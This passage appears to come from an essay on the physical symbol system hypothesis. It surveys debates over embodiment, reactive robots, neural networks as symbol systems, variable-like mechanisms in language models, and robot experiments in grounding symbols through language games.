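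### Kirsh's reply and Nilsson's elephants

In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) asks whether 97% of human activity could do without concepts, as he understood Brooks to claim. He takes having a concept to mean being able to recognise what different things have in common and to combine that common feature with other ideas. Someone with the concept of red can think about red apples and red paint, including ones they have never seen.

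Kirsh agrees that people can do a surprising amount without this. His best example is a jigsaw puzzle, where a player does not have to plan ahead, because a correct piece never spoils a later move, and can find out which details matter by trying a piece in the gap. This kind of control works when the situation contains enough cues to determine the next action and no move leads to a trap.

He lists five kinds of activity that do not meet these conditions:

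1. Dealing with other people, which often requires predicting what they will do.
2. Preparing for events that are out of sight or in the future.
3. Following a recipe or taking advice, which means applying somebody else's description to one's own position.
4. Solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper it will take to wrap a parcel.
5. Creative activity that nothing in the surroundings prompts, including much of language.

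Making tea takes both simple skills and thought. Pouring and stirring might need no concepts, but someone has to think about how many guests there are, what cups and biscuits they will need, and whether a loaded tray will stay balanced on the way to the parlour.

Kirsh also doubts that skills without concepts would transfer. A controller that finds soda cans by a red streak and a shiny curved surface will not pick up a coffee cup. Its designers can add another layer for cups, and another for flyswatters, but a system that represents the shape and weight of objects could handle all three. A household robot that chooses a snack by checking whether it is hungrier than it is thirsty could not weigh taste, diet and the prospect of a good lunch.

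Kirsh's arguments that people need concepts are strong, but they are weaker as a defence of symbolic AI, because he allows that a system might have concepts without passing symbols around inside it. Neural networks have made that possibility much more plausible than it was in 1991. The 97% figure is not a measurement. Kirsh points out that the share of life that needs concepts depends on how one counts abilities, and language has given people a vast number of new ones.

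Brooks chose the title "Elephants Don't Play Chess" to complain that it was unfair to dismiss his robots for what they could not do, when nobody objects that a medical expert system cannot climb mountains. Nilsson replied in 2007 that elephants do not play chess. Brooks was entitled to start with simple abilities, but Newell and Simon's hypothesis concerns action with the same scope as human action, which includes chess. A robot as capable as an elephant, if it really worked without symbols, would show that a great deal of intelligence does not need them, but not how people do the things that elephants can't.

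### Concepts that take their structure from the body

Lakoff and Johnson addressed those remaining abilities in the 1980s, arguing that abstract thought borrows its structure from bodily experience. People learn how containers work by putting food into their mouths and walking in and out of rooms. If a coin is in a purse and the purse is in a drawer, the coin is in the drawer. According to Lakoff and Johnson, people use this same pattern when they reason that whales are in the class of mammals, mammals are in the class of animals, and so whales are animals. They also argued that people describe prices as rising because they have seen piles get higher as things are added.

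If this is right, the symbolic approach has the order backwards, since it starts with formal rules and treats the body as a source of input. But a program can follow a pattern of reasoning without having the bodily experience it came from. With the rule "if IN(x, y) and IN(y, z), add IN(x, z)", it reaches the same conclusion about the coin and about the whale. It is much harder to write rules for extending a metaphor to new cases, such as a price falling off a cliff. Psychologists have since tested whether people use their bodily systems to understand language, but even a positive result would not settle whether every thinker has to.

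In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch made the broader claim that the world does not come already divided into objects and properties for a mind to represent. Colour was one of their main examples. Most people have three types of colour-sensitive cell in the eye and many birds have four, so two surfaces that match for a person can look different to a pigeon. Which surfaces share a colour therefore depends partly on the perceiver's body, and a predicate such as RED in a symbolic AI system already depends on human vision.

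They also cited an experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who raised kittens in the dark except for short periods in a lit apparatus. One kitten walked while a harness carried another through the same movements. The kittens that had walked learned to guide their movements by sight, and those that had only ridden did not, at least at first. The experiment is good evidence that moving oneself helps to develop visual skill, but it has little bearing on concepts. The colour example shows that some categories depend on the body, but it is less clear that the concept of a prime number does.

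Brooks (1993) tried to turn these ideas into engineering. *The Engineering of Physical Grounding* proposed a humanlike head with moving eyes and hearing, along with a dexterous arm, in which everything would rest on basic patterns of sensing and movement. Brooks wanted to find out whether such patterns could support abstract ideas, and whether a system that could reason about space could reuse that ability to make symbols. He thought only building the machine could answer these questions.

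The resulting robot, Cog, did not settle them. Dreyfus writes that it achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett, who had worked on it with Brooks, told Dreyfus that progress had been slow because the project had too few graduate students. Dreyfus thought the mistake was to assume that insect-like abilities lie on a continuous path to human ones. He quoted his brother, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Cog's failure is weak evidence against the idea that concepts grow out of bodily skills, because it was a single underfunded project, but Cog provided no evidence for the idea either.

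### Why Dreyfus thought Heideggerian AI failed

Brooks's robots resemble what Dreyfus had asked for, and he called them an important advance, but he argues that they "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". They respond only to a few fixed features that their builders chose, and they do not learn, so the question of what is relevant in a new situation never comes up.

Dreyfus made the same objection to Pengi, a program by Phil Agre and David Chapman that played a video game in which penguins kick blocks of ice at the player. Agre had drawn on Heidegger. Pengi represented things by the role they played for the player at that moment, rather than tracking each block as a separate object, so any block that filled a given role triggered the same response. Dreyfus thought this captured something true about how people use things. But Agre had fixed the possible roles and responses beforehand,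 so Pengi could not discover that something else had become important.

Dreyfus had more hope for Walter Freeman's model of how rabbits recognise smells. When a rabbit sniffs, activity across its whole olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first handles smell, settles into one of several stable patterns. Each pattern reflects what that kind of smell has meant to the rabbit, such as something to eat. When the rabbit learns a new smell, all the other patterns shift slightly. Dreyfus believed this might explain how past experience makes some things stand out as relevant without the brain searching through stored facts.

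Even so, Dreyfus concluded that a computer model of such a brain would not be enough. What matters to us depends on our needs, our size, how we move, what gives us pleasure and pain, and the culture we grew up in. A program would need a detailed model of all this before things could matter to it as they do to us, and he thought there was no chance of anyone building one. Language models weaken this conclusion considerably, because they have learned a great deal about what matters to people from what people have written, without anyone first modeling a human body. Dreyfus may have cared more about whether anything matters to the models themselves, which is a different question.

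### Whether a simulated body would do

If intelligence does need a body, a simulated one might be enough, depending on what the body is supposed to contribute. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, makes situatedness and embodiment separate cornerstones of his approach. A situated system deals with its surroundings as they are at that moment, and an embodied one has a physical body. An airline booking system is situated but has no body, while a factory robot that repeats the same spraying movement has a body but is not situated.

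Simulation worked well for Brooks himself when he was developing a controller. In 1986 his group ran the control layers of his robot Allen on a simulated robot as well as the real one. The simulation included errors of up to 5% in every turn and movement, and sonar beams that bounced off several walls before returning. Brooks warned that anything less realistic leads to incorrect control programs. The simulated body was enough for the layers because each movement changed what the sensors detected next.

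But a simulated world contains only the details that somebody put into it, which removes his main reason for using the world as its own model. Pengi's game has the same limitation. For example, if a simulation's designer left out allergies, an agent in it never has to notice an unexpected goldenrod allergy. A richer simulation would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Simulation also poses a problem for grounding, because a symbol that tracks a horse in a simulation tracks only a pattern in the computer's memory. Harnad's point about the robot reply applies here, since no amount of computing can replace a camera that receives light from a real horse. If the simulation were accurate enough, an engineer could connect the simulated robot's controller to a real camera and motors, and its symbols would then start to track real horses. On Lakoff and Johnson's view, by contrast, a simulated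 body might serve as well as a real one, because concepts take a structure from the body, and a simulation can have the same structure.

A simulated body and its world would also run on an ordinary computer. If that were enough for general intelligence, a physical symbol system would have produced it, and Newell and Simon could count this in favour of their hypothesis. The support would be weaker than they hoped, because they claimed that an intelligent system itself has the architecture of a symbol system, and a simulated Allen has Allen's architecture regardless of how the computer running it works.

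## Whether reactive robots and neural networks are symbol systems

Brooks's robots moved around offices without a central model of the world, and critics of symbolic AI took them as evidence that much of intelligence does not need symbols. In 1993, Vera and Simon replied in *Cognitive Science* to supporters of situated action, the view that people and robots mostly respond directly to their surroundings. Vera and Simon agreed that people and robots often respond this way, but argued that they use symbols to do so, and that the best-known programs and robots of situated action were symbol systems.

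If that is right, these robots are no counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires a physical symbol system. But this depends largely on what counts as a symbol. For Vera and Simon, a pattern is a symbol if it denotes something and the system can tell it from other patterns and behave differently as a result. The pattern can be made of anything. They think the firing of a neuron can be a symbol just as a tiny magnetic field can, and they describe the information in DNA as symbolic too.

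### Brooks's creatures, Pengi and Navlab

Vera and Simon call Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems", because the robots turn sensor information into symbols and process these to produce the symbols that drive the motors. They doubt that Brooks's method would extend to harder problems. An ant can zigzag home by dealing with each obstacle as it meets it, but a chimpanzee carried to hidden food by a roundabout route will later take the most direct way back, which seems to require a lasting representation of the area.

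Agre and Chapman's Pengi played a video game in which bees chase the player's penguin. It had rules such as "when you are being chased, run away", and it represented things by their roles, such as "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me". Agre and Chapman said that this was not a symbol in the traditional sense because it was not tied to a particular bee. Vera and Simon reply that, by this reasoning, "that bee" and "she" would not be symbols either. The-bee-that-is-chasing-me denotes whichever bee is doing the chasing, much as "the winner" denotes whoever wins. Vera had also helped to build a model of an expert *Super Mario Bros. 3* player in Soar, a standard symbolic system, and the model used a similar symbol for the closest enemy.

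Vera and Simon cited Navlab, a robot vehicle, as evidence that a symbolic system can both plan and react quickly. Navlab drove half a mile through a suburban neighbourhood, including three intersections, at 8 to 10 miles per hour, and later exceeded 40 on a public highway. It planned a route on an internal map and reacted to obstacles as it met them. In one version, a neural network followed the road but could not choose turns to reach a destination. When such a choice was needed, another module overrode the network and let the map-based navigator drive. Vera and Simon added in a footnote that they believed the network was symbolic too, but they did not argue for it.

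### Two ways to solve the Tower of Hanoi

Supporters of situated action often contrasted planning in the head with choosing each step by looking at the world. Vera and Simon used the Tower of Hanoi puzzle to try to show that a symbolic program can do either. The puzzle has three pegs, and several disks of different sizes start on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player must move them all to peg C, one at a time, without placing any disk on a smaller one.

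One program solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by breaking goals into smaller goals. To move three disks from A to C, it must first move the top two to B, which requires first moving the smallest to C. It keeps the unfinished goals in a list called a stack and works through them without needing to check the pegs.

The other program keeps no stack. Before each move it finds the largest disk that is not yet on C. If that disk cannot move there, the program finds the largest disk in the way and sets the goal of moving it to the remaining peg. If something blocks that disk as well, the program repeats the step until it finds a disk that can move. Then it forgets its goal and looks again. With three disks, numbered from the smallest, it does the following:

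| Peg A | Peg B | Peg C | Largest disk not on C | Largest disk in its way | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | – | – | 3 | 2, which is under 1 | 1 to C |
| 2, 3 | – | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 to B |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 to B |
| 3 | 1, 2 | – | 3 | none | 3 to C |
| – | 1, 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 to A |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | none | 2 to C |
| 1 | – | 2, 3 | 1 | none | 1 to C |

Both programs make the same seven moves unless someone interferes. Suppose that after the third move a bystander takes disk 1 off peg B and puts it on C. The program with the stack still has "move disk 3 to C" as its next step, which would now put the largest disk on the smallest. The program that checks the pegs detects that disk 1 is in the way, moves it back to B and carries on, using one extra move.

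People use both methods. Beginners often use something like the looking strategy and shift towards planning whole stacks of moves as they improve. Looking can also fail because the relevant facts are out of sight. Jill Larkin, who built a program that solved several tasks by looking, recorded 100 mistakes that people made while brewing coffee. In 70 of them, the equipment hid something important, such as whether the pot was already full.

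The comparison shows that a system's reliance on what it currently senses is no evidence that it lacks symbols, but not that every such system has them. Vera and Simon wrote the looking program as a set of explicit rules, so it was clearly symbolic. They also gave it ready-made tests such as "largest disk not on the goal peg", whereas a robot would have to work out which disk that was from a camera image. They admit that this kind of perception is very hard to simulate.

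### Clancey's reply

Clancey replied to Vera and Simon in the same volume of the journal, accusing them of a category error. People write sentences and draw maps, then look at them again, rearrange them and think about what they mean. Clancey calls these first-person representations, because the person who has them also interprets them. A scientist who finds that certain brain activity goes with certain sights can describe the activity as a code, but the code is a representation for the scientist. Similarly, a geneticist can read DNA, but the organism that carries it does not interpret it.

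Vera and Simon model a driver with the rule "if the road curves to the left, turn to the left". They say perception must store a symbol for the curve in the driver's memory before the rule can apply. Clancey thinks this mistakes a description of the driver's behaviour for something in the driver's head. An animal running through a forest steers round the trees without describing them to itself. He accepts that symbolic models describe behaviour well and can control useful robots such as Navlab. But he writes that "we can model anything symbolically", so a successful model is weak evidence about what is inside the thing it models, just as a weather program does not show that clouds contain symbols.

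The charge of a category error is too strong. Newell proposed the link with everyday symbols only as a hypothesis, and he could be wrong about it without being confused. Clancey's first-person standard also excludes too much. It would rule out Shakey, which is about as clear an example of a physical symbol system as there is, because no part of Shakey looked at the expression INROOM(BOX1,RCLK) and considered what it meant.

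Clancey is more persuasive when he complains that the term "symbol system" has stopped being useful. If Brooks's robots are orthodox symbol systems, he says, then so are vending machines, expert systems, Soar, cats and people, and the label gives a robot designer very little information.

Brooks's six-legged robot Genghis is a good test of this complaint. According to Anderson and Perlis, it represents each leg's position by two numbers, how far forward the leg is and how high. A controller repeatedly adds the six forward numbers and sends the total to every leg, so that when one leg swings forward, the others move back slightly. Other controllers swing any raised leg forward and put it down again. The robot walks when a timer raises the legs three at a time, for example every 2.4 seconds. The legs also affect one another without any messages, because lifting one puts more weight on the other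 five.

Anderson and Perlis agree with Vera and Simon that Pengi's internal states denote things, if only by their role. They find it much harder to see denotation in Genghis. Its numbers depend on its legs, but the robot cannot systematically combine these numbers into larger expressions. Stretching the word "symbol" to include them would not remove the difference between them and Pengi's representation of a bee.

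### ALVINN and the difference between symbols and signals

ALVINN, the Navlab network in Vera and Simon's footnote, is a harder case because it did something that takes people weeks to learn. According to Riddle's lecture notes (1999), its input was a 30 by 32 grid of brightness values from a forward-facing camera, and its output was a steering direction. It learned from about five minutes of a person's driving.

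The version that textbooks usually describe has four units between the 960 inputs and 30 outputs. Each of the four multiplies every brightness value by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a level of activity between 0 and 1. The outputs represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and each computes its activity from the four units in the same way. The network was trained to produce a small hill of activity centred on the direction the driver had chosen, and the vehicle steered towards the centre of the hill. If outputs 14, 15 and 16 have activities of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the centre is at 15. If the activity of output 16 rises to 0.9, the centre moves to about 15.17, and the vehicle turns slightly further to the right.

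Dean Pomerleau, who built ALVINN, wrote the reply with David Touretzky. They insist on distinguishing symbols from signals, and they count the network's states as signals. The strings G6 and G7 in the bus program could be any two strings, and it makes no difference how alike they look. Similarity does matter in ALVINN, because similar views of the road produce similar activity in the four units, which produces similar steering. If an engineer replaced every pattern of activity with an arbitrary label and listed the right steering direction for each label, the vehicle could steer for any view on the list, but the labels would not help it with a view halfway between two of them.

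ALVINN also has nothing like an expression, since it does not store its patterns for later or join them into larger ones. Touretzky had made the same point in 1993 about a network by Terry Regier that learned to recognise relations such as "above" and "into" in cartoon images. He thought it contained no symbols, because symbols can be composed into systematic combinations and this network could only report that a relation was present. Smolensky had said in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that the numbers in such networks stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use to describe a task.

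Vera and Simon's 1994 reply kept their definition of a symbol as a pattern that denotes. By that definition ALVINN easily qualifies as a symbol system, since the hill of activity denotes a steering direction and the vehicle acts on it. The dispute was over whether to call the network's states symbols, not how the network worked, and it matters only because the physical symbol system hypothesis is stated in terms of symbols.

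### The choice facing the hypothesis

If any pattern that denotes something counts as a symbol, then the claim that intelligence requires symbols is nearly guaranteed to be true, because any system that behaves intelligently must have internal states that vary with its surroundings. The claim that symbols are sufficient for intelligence becomes almost as safe. Touretzky and Pomerleau point out that physical symbol systems are universal computers, so they can simulate anything computable, and only someone who thinks the mind is not a physical process would deny that this is enough. Nilsson, who defended the physical symbol system hypothesis, also saw this problem. He wrote in 2007 that a computer can simulate any physical process as accurately as one likes, but that describing the simulation in terms of symbols rather than signals "can be unmanageably cumbersome".

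In places, Vera and Simon require more of a symbol system than denotation. In their conclusion, they write that a physical symbol system can handle patterns of arbitrary variety and complexity, build complex structures out of them, and store and modify those structures in memory. Neither Brooks's robots nor ALVINN meets this requirement. In Allen, for example, each module held a few values and passed messages along fixed wires, and nothing in the robot could build a new structure out of old ones. It is hard to see how Vera and Simon can keep both this demanding definition and the claim that Brooks's robots and ALVINN are orthodox symbol systems.

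Under the demanding definition, the physical symbol system hypothesis could be false. Harnad requires symbols to be arbitrary tokens, and Newell and Simon require that a symbol can designate any expression. A generally intelligent system without such symbols would refute the claim that symbol systems are necessary for general intelligence. Genghis and ALVINN do not refute that claim, since walking and staying on a road are a small part of what people do. But they are evidence that some skilled behaviour does not need symbols, which is what Brooks mainly wanted to show.

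Some networks fall in between. Touretzky described work by Jeffrey Elman on networks that process sentences one word at a time. In those networks, the same word produces a slightly different state in each context, so a cluster of nearby points in a continuous space plays the role of a symbol. Such a state isn't an exactly copied token like G6, but it isn't tied to one sensor reading either. The network forms it during training. Touretzky advised finding out what the symbols in people's heads are like instead of assuming that they resemble marks on a tape.

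### Variables inside language models

Researchers can now look for such states in networks that reason far better than those available in 1993. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how models complete patterns of unfamiliar words. A typical problem might be "zup mel zup, dar kib dar, fon pel …". To answer "fon", the model has to follow the rule that the third word repeats the first, whatever the words are.

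The group found three steps, each carried out by attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads in the early layers convert each word into something like a variable, based on how it relates to the words around it, so "zup", "dar" and "fon" all become roughly "A" and the middle words become "B". Heads in the middle layers use these variables to predict that A comes next. Heads in the later layers then look up which word A currently stands for and produce "fon". To check that the model used these steps, the researchers copied internal activity from one problem into another and tested whether the answer changed as they expected.

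This is much closer to a symbol than anything in ALVINN. A rule such as "if ICY(x) and ON(y, x), add LATE(y)" is general because its variables can stand for any word, and the last step resembles a program that follows an address to fetch what is stored there. Nobody programmed the model to have variables, so it is evidence that learning to predict text can produce them. This gives defenders of Newell and Simon unexpected support, because one of the strongest rivals to their hypothesis appears to have developed part of the machinery they said was necessary.

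The resemblance has limits. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that when a text places Alice in one country and Bob in another, a language model adds a kind of tag, itself a vector, to its representations of Alice and her country, and a different tag to those of Bob and his. These tags lie in a continuous space, and the closer together two of them are, the harder it is for the model to tell them apart. The bus program, by contrast, never confuses G6 with G7. The names in a problem also affect a model's performance, as the disguised planning problems showed, but they would make no difference to a strict symbol system. So the evidence favours something like Touretzky's clusters, which behave like symbols for many purposes but like signals when there are too many of them or they are unfamiliar.

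### Nilsson's prediction and machine proofs

In the same 2007 essay, Nilsson predicted that systems able to do things like proving theorems would be best explained as using symbols and logic, whatever they were made of. Theorem proving is a fair test of this because it was among the first successes of symbolic AI and does not involve steering or walking.

Neural networks now prove very hard theorems. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) describes AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Anthropic and then OpenAI released the proofs that month, both with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules that act on the form of the expressions, so Lean is a symbol system even by Harnad's strict definition.

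Nilsson was clearly right about the proofs, because the only way to explain why one is correct is to follow its symbols and logic. He was partly right about how a model arrives at a proof, because a language model that reasons at length writes out intermediate steps and reads them back before it continues. Clancey said people do the same with sentences and diagrams. The model and its text together therefore store, copy and combine symbol structures as Newell and Simon described.

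The variables that Yang and colleagues found are a reason to think that symbols will also be part of the explanation of what happens inside the network between one written step and the next. But the problems they studied involved repeating patterns of a few words, and no one has traced how a model comes up with the idea for a proof in complexity theory. If that turns out to depend mostly on similarities between vectors, as ALVINN's steering did, the "necessary" half of the hypothesis will hold only because the model writes its steps down.

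## Robots that develop their own words

Language models formed variables that nobody had programmed, but they learned from text that people wrote. A critic can therefore say that any meaning in their words comes from the writers. The same complaint applies to Shakey, whose builders chose its symbols, and to Harnad's networks, which learn names from a teacher who already knows them. Some researchers concluded that a machine has to develop its own words, with nobody supplying the meanings.

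### The zero semantical commitment condition

The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), turned this demand into a test, which they call the zero semantical commitment condition. It has three parts:

1. The designers may not build in anything that already has meaning. Taddeo and Floridi call this innatism.
2. Nobody who already understands may supply meanings from outside. They call this externalism.
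3. The machine may use resources of its own, such as sensors, motors, memory and learning procedures, as long as these have no meaning to begin with.

A list pairing words with sensor readings would not solve the symbol grounding problem, however well it worked, because someone who already knew the words would have had to write it.

Taddeo and Floridi applied the condition to eight proposals from the previous fifteen years and found that all eight broke it. They accept that such systems may work as engineering, but say each assumes what it was supposed to explain. They argue that Harnad's scheme fails because somebody chooses the training pictures and corrects the network's answers. Networks that learn without a teacher also fail, they argue, because designers give them biases and feature detectors and then check whether the resulting groups make sense.

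Learning from rewards does no better. A system called CLARION learns by trial and error which actions achieve its goals, but its programmer decides what counts as a goal, a success or a punishment. Simulated evolution doesn't remove the difficulty, because the programmer still writes the formula that determines which machines survive.

Another of the eight proposals concerns Kismet, a robot head at MIT. A trainer shows it a green object while saying "green", hides the object, and brings it back only if Kismet looks for it and makes a similar sound. Taddeo and Floridi say this training differs little from loading a table of words into the robot. They add that Kismet would treat "green" as the name of that one object, much as "Blackie" names one dog.

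Taddeo and Floridi's verdict on another robot seems too harsh. The robot recorded its distance from an object at regular intervals and grouped similar curves together, so that approaching the object and moving away from it fell into different groups. Taddeo and Floridi object that the programmers supplied the axes of distance and time. But a way of storing measurements looks like the kind of resource that the third part of the condition allows, and they give no clear rule for telling permitted resources from forbidden ones.

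### Steels's claim to have solved the problem

The roboticist Luc Steels, who worked in Brussels and at a Sony laboratory in Paris, accepted much of this demand and claimed to have met it. In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, Steels (2008) calls a symbol grounded if the system has a method for deciding which things it applies to, such as a procedure that classifies sensor data. By that standard, Shakey already had grounded symbols, since it could carry out a command to approach a big pyramid in the next room. But its programmers had decided how it would recognise "big" and "pyramid", so the meanings were theirs. Steels thinks Searle's criticism was justified on this point.

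He believes that supervised learning will never solve the problem. A robot trained on examples finds its own way of recognising a ball, but people still choose the examples and supply both the words and the categories. Instead, he proposes letting machines invent words and agree on their meanings among themselves.

Steels also blames much of the dispute on the word "symbol". In a programming language such as LISP, a symbol is a memory address that points to a stored name, and perhaps to a value, a function and other properties. He calls this a c-symbol, for computer science. An m-symbol, for meaning, is something people use by convention to stand for what matters to them. The bus program's G6 is a c-symbol, while the word "bus", spoken by a passenger, is an m-symbol. A programmer can write a neural network in LISP, so using c-symbols doesn't commit anyone to a theory of the mind.

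Steels thinks philosophers who missed this distinction rejected traditional AI largely by mistake. That is a fair defence of programmers but a weaker one of Newell and Simon, who hypothesised that general intelligence requires c-symbol machinery.

### The colour guessing game

In Steels's best-known experiments, agents play a game in which one names a colour and another guesses which sample it means. In one version, the agents are humanoid robots that walk up to a table of colour samples. *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language* (Steels and Belpaeme, 2005) describes the procedure in detail for simulated agents, typically ten of them. These agents receive measurements of the light reflected by 1,269 standard painted chips. A model of human colour vision turns each measurement into three numbers, for lightness, red against green, and yellow against blue.

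An agent starts with no colour categories. Each category it creates begins with a single unit that responds most strongly to one colour. The unit's response to a colour chip at distance *d* from that colour is exp(−*d*²/2*s*²), where *s* sets how broad the unit is. The response is 1 for a perfect match, about 0.61 when *d* equals *s*, and about 0.14 when *d* is twice *s*. A category can gain more units, and its response is the weighted sum of theirs. The agent puts each chip in the category that responds to it most strongly.

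A round of the game goes as follows:

1. **Scene.** Two agents see the same few chips, chosen at random.
2. **Topic.** One agent, the speaker, has one of the chips in mind. The hearer does not know which.
3. **Category.** The speaker looks for a category that contains the topic and none of the other chips. If it has none, the round fails, and the speaker creates a new category or adjusts an old one.
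4. **Word.** The speaker says the word that it links most strongly to the category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado", and gives the link a strength of 0.5.
5. **Guess.** The hearer finds the category that it links most strongly to the word, and points to the chip that fits best. If the word is new to the hearer, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer links the word to a category that singles out that chip.
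6. **Outcome.** The round succeeds if the hearer has pointed to the topic. If not, the speaker shows it the right chip.

After each round, the agents update the strengths of their links between words and categories. Suppose the speaker links "wabado" to one category with strength 0.6 and to another with strength 0.3, and uses the stronger link. The hearer links "wabado" to its own category with strength 0.5, and "bolima" to the same category with strength 0.4. If the round succeeds, the speaker's links change to 0.7 and 0.2, and the hearer's to 0.6 and 0.3. If it fails, each agent lowers the link it used by 0.1. Successful words become more likely to be used again and competing words less likely, so the group settles on a shared vocabulary without central control.

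*A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* explains that two robots looking at the same thing from different places, in different light, get different camera readings. The agents therefore could not simply send each other their readings. A word can still pick out the right thing because it names a category, which covers a range of readings.

Words also make the agents' categories more alike. When Steels and Belpaeme had ten agents play only the category part of the game, the agents learned within 1,000 rounds to single out the topic nearly every time. But they divided up the colours differently from one another, although they all had the same simulated eyes and drew on the same chips. In the full game, agents also score each category by how well it works in communication, and their categories become more similar, though never identical.

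Steels reports that a population of 20 agents reached "almost total success" in the guessing game, where pointing at random to one of four chips would be right a quarter of the time. He concludes that there was "no human prior design to supply the symbols or their semantics", and that the grounding problem is therefore solved.

The game also avoids the problem that Taddeo and Floridi saw in Kismet's "green". The chips change from round to round, so the agents have to apply their words to new samples, and a word that named only one chip would soon fail.

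An earlier experiment, Talking Heads, ran the game on a larger scale with real cameras. Steels (2001), in *Language Games for Autonomous Robots*, describes pairs of cameras pointed at coloured shapes on a whiteboard. Software agents travelled over the internet between installations in several places and took turns controlling the cameras. In three months they played nearly half a million games and produced thousands of words, of which about 300 formed a stable core. But members of the public could create agents and teach them words, so the vocabulary was partly human. This makes the experiment weaker evidence than the colour game for the claim that machines can do without our meanings.

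### Two robots and four lights

In *Symbol grounding in communicative mobile robots* (2001), Paul Vogt, who had worked with Steels, tested the idea on two small wheeled robots made of LEGO. He placed them among four lights mounted at different heights, and each robot had four light sensors at matching heights. Each robot turned on the spot, recorded the brightness at each sensor, and treated each peak as a light. The robots began with no categories and no words.

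For each peak, the robot divided the four readings by the largest of them. For example, readings of 50, 200, 40 and 10 would become 0.25, 1, 0.2 and 0.05. The sensor level with the light normally gave the largest reading, so the position of the 1 showed which light the robot had detected. The robots' categories were regions in the space of these four numbers. The robots linked the categories to invented words by playing a guessing game much like the colour game.

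Vogt recorded 1,000 scenes and then used them to run the games on a computer, in ten runs of 10,000 games each. Choosing at random would have succeeded 23.5% of the time. Because the robots stood in different places, one sometimes detected a light that the other missed, which limited success to 79.5% on average. The robots were doing well after about 1,000 games, and by the end they succeeded in just under 80% of games, close to that limit. Each scene came up about ten times in a run, which probably made the task easier than using new scenes each time.

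The robots used 16 words successfully, about seven of them often, and the common words nearly always referred to a single light. They had far more categories than words, because a light gives different readings from different places. The robots used the same word for a light even when its category varied, and Vogt concluded that communication helps to solve the grounding problem.

Taddeo and Floridi reject Vogt's approach, based on a later paper of his, for two reasons. Vogt defines a symbol as a combination of a form, a meaning and a thing referred to, and they reply that this combination exists only for somebody who can already interpret it. That objection is reasonable, because defining a symbol this way cannot ground a robot's words. They also say that the guessing game only shows how robots come to share symbols that are already grounded, and they compare it to adding more people who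 have nothing but a Chinese dictionary. This second objection does not fit the 2001 experiment. A person with only the dictionary never sees a horse, but Vogt's robots detected the lights and built their categories from what they detected.

A more serious weakness is the feedback. The robots were supposed to find out after each game whether they had meant the same light, but earlier attempts to let them do this physically had failed. Vogt therefore had the program compare the two robots' sensor readings and tell both of them the result. Animals can't compare their sensations directly, and Steels and Belpaeme ruled out this sort of telepathy for their own agents. Vogt's results show that two robots can agree on words if they are reliably told whether they meant the same light, but not how they could find this out for themselves, which is a difficult part of the problem.

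### What the designers still supplied

The designers of these experiments did not supply words or categories, but they did shape how the agents perceived the world. Vogt matched the sensors to the lights, which made the lights much easier to tell apart. Steels and Belpaeme gave every agent the same model of an average human eye. Jameson objected in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations* that this leaves out much of the variation among people who sort colours. Taddeo and Floridi's condition permits sensors, but a model of the human eye also makes some colour categories more likely than others.

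More is built into the game than into the sensors. The agents are programmed to take turns, to treat a word as a name for something in view, and to interpret pointing as picking out a chip, whereas human infants have to develop these abilities. When an audience member asked what was innate in his robots, Steels named the basic machinery, such as a memory that links words and categories in both directions. The script for the game was built in too.

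The hardest question is whether the reward for success makes colours meaningful to the robots, because Steels says that something is meaningful only if it is important to somebody in some way. His example is a four-year-old's drawing of a British double-decker bus. She drew the conductor large and in the middle, and made the windows bigger towards the front, where children like to sit, so the drawing shows what mattered to her about buses. The colour of a chip matters to a robot only because its program raises a number when the round succeeds, and Taddeo and Floridi made the same complaint about CLARION. Steels can reply that evolution gave the child her interests. But he also says that solving the problem requires understanding how individuals come to choose the meanings they find worthwhile, and the agents in the colour game never choose what to care about.

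In 2011 Cangelosi accepted much of Steels's claim, but he thought one part of the problem, how symbols come to combine, was still unsolved, and the guessing game does not address it. An agent can learn that "wabado" picks out a range of greens, but it cannot combine the word with another to describe something it has never seen, as Harnad's learner does with "zebra". Cangelosi also asked why, if the grounding problem was solved, nobody had built a robot that learns language as children do. His other open questions include how a robot could learn words for numbers and what kind of robot experiment would count as a breakthrough.

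### Naming one's own movements

Two years after their review, Taddeo and Floridi offered their own solution in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), which starts from actions rather than perceived objects. They reject language games as a starting point because players who negotiate meanings must already share purposes and a means of communication, which brings in meaning from outside.

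Their agent consists of two connected machines. The first acts in the world, and each kind of action puts it in a particular internal state. The second reads the first machine's states and has no direct contact with the world. When it reads a state for the first time, it assigns the state an unused symbol and stores the pair. When it reads the same state again, it reuses the symbol.

For example, a robot might turn left by 15 degrees and later by 30. If its first machine is too coarse to register the difference, both turns produce the same internal state and get the same symbol. The second machine is coarser still, so it may also give left and right turns the same symbol, which then means something like "turning". At this stage the meaning of a symbol is the internal state that the action produces, and the robot does not need a goal, a teacher or a partner.

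In Taddeo and Floridi's scenario, agents ground their symbols before they communicate. Agents that reliably link symbols to states survive better, because connections that they use often grow stronger and because their environment favors stable links. The agents then play guessing games about when to feed and when to hide from predators, and those that respond correctly live longer. Taddeo and Floridi argue that the games only spread symbols that each agent has already grounded.

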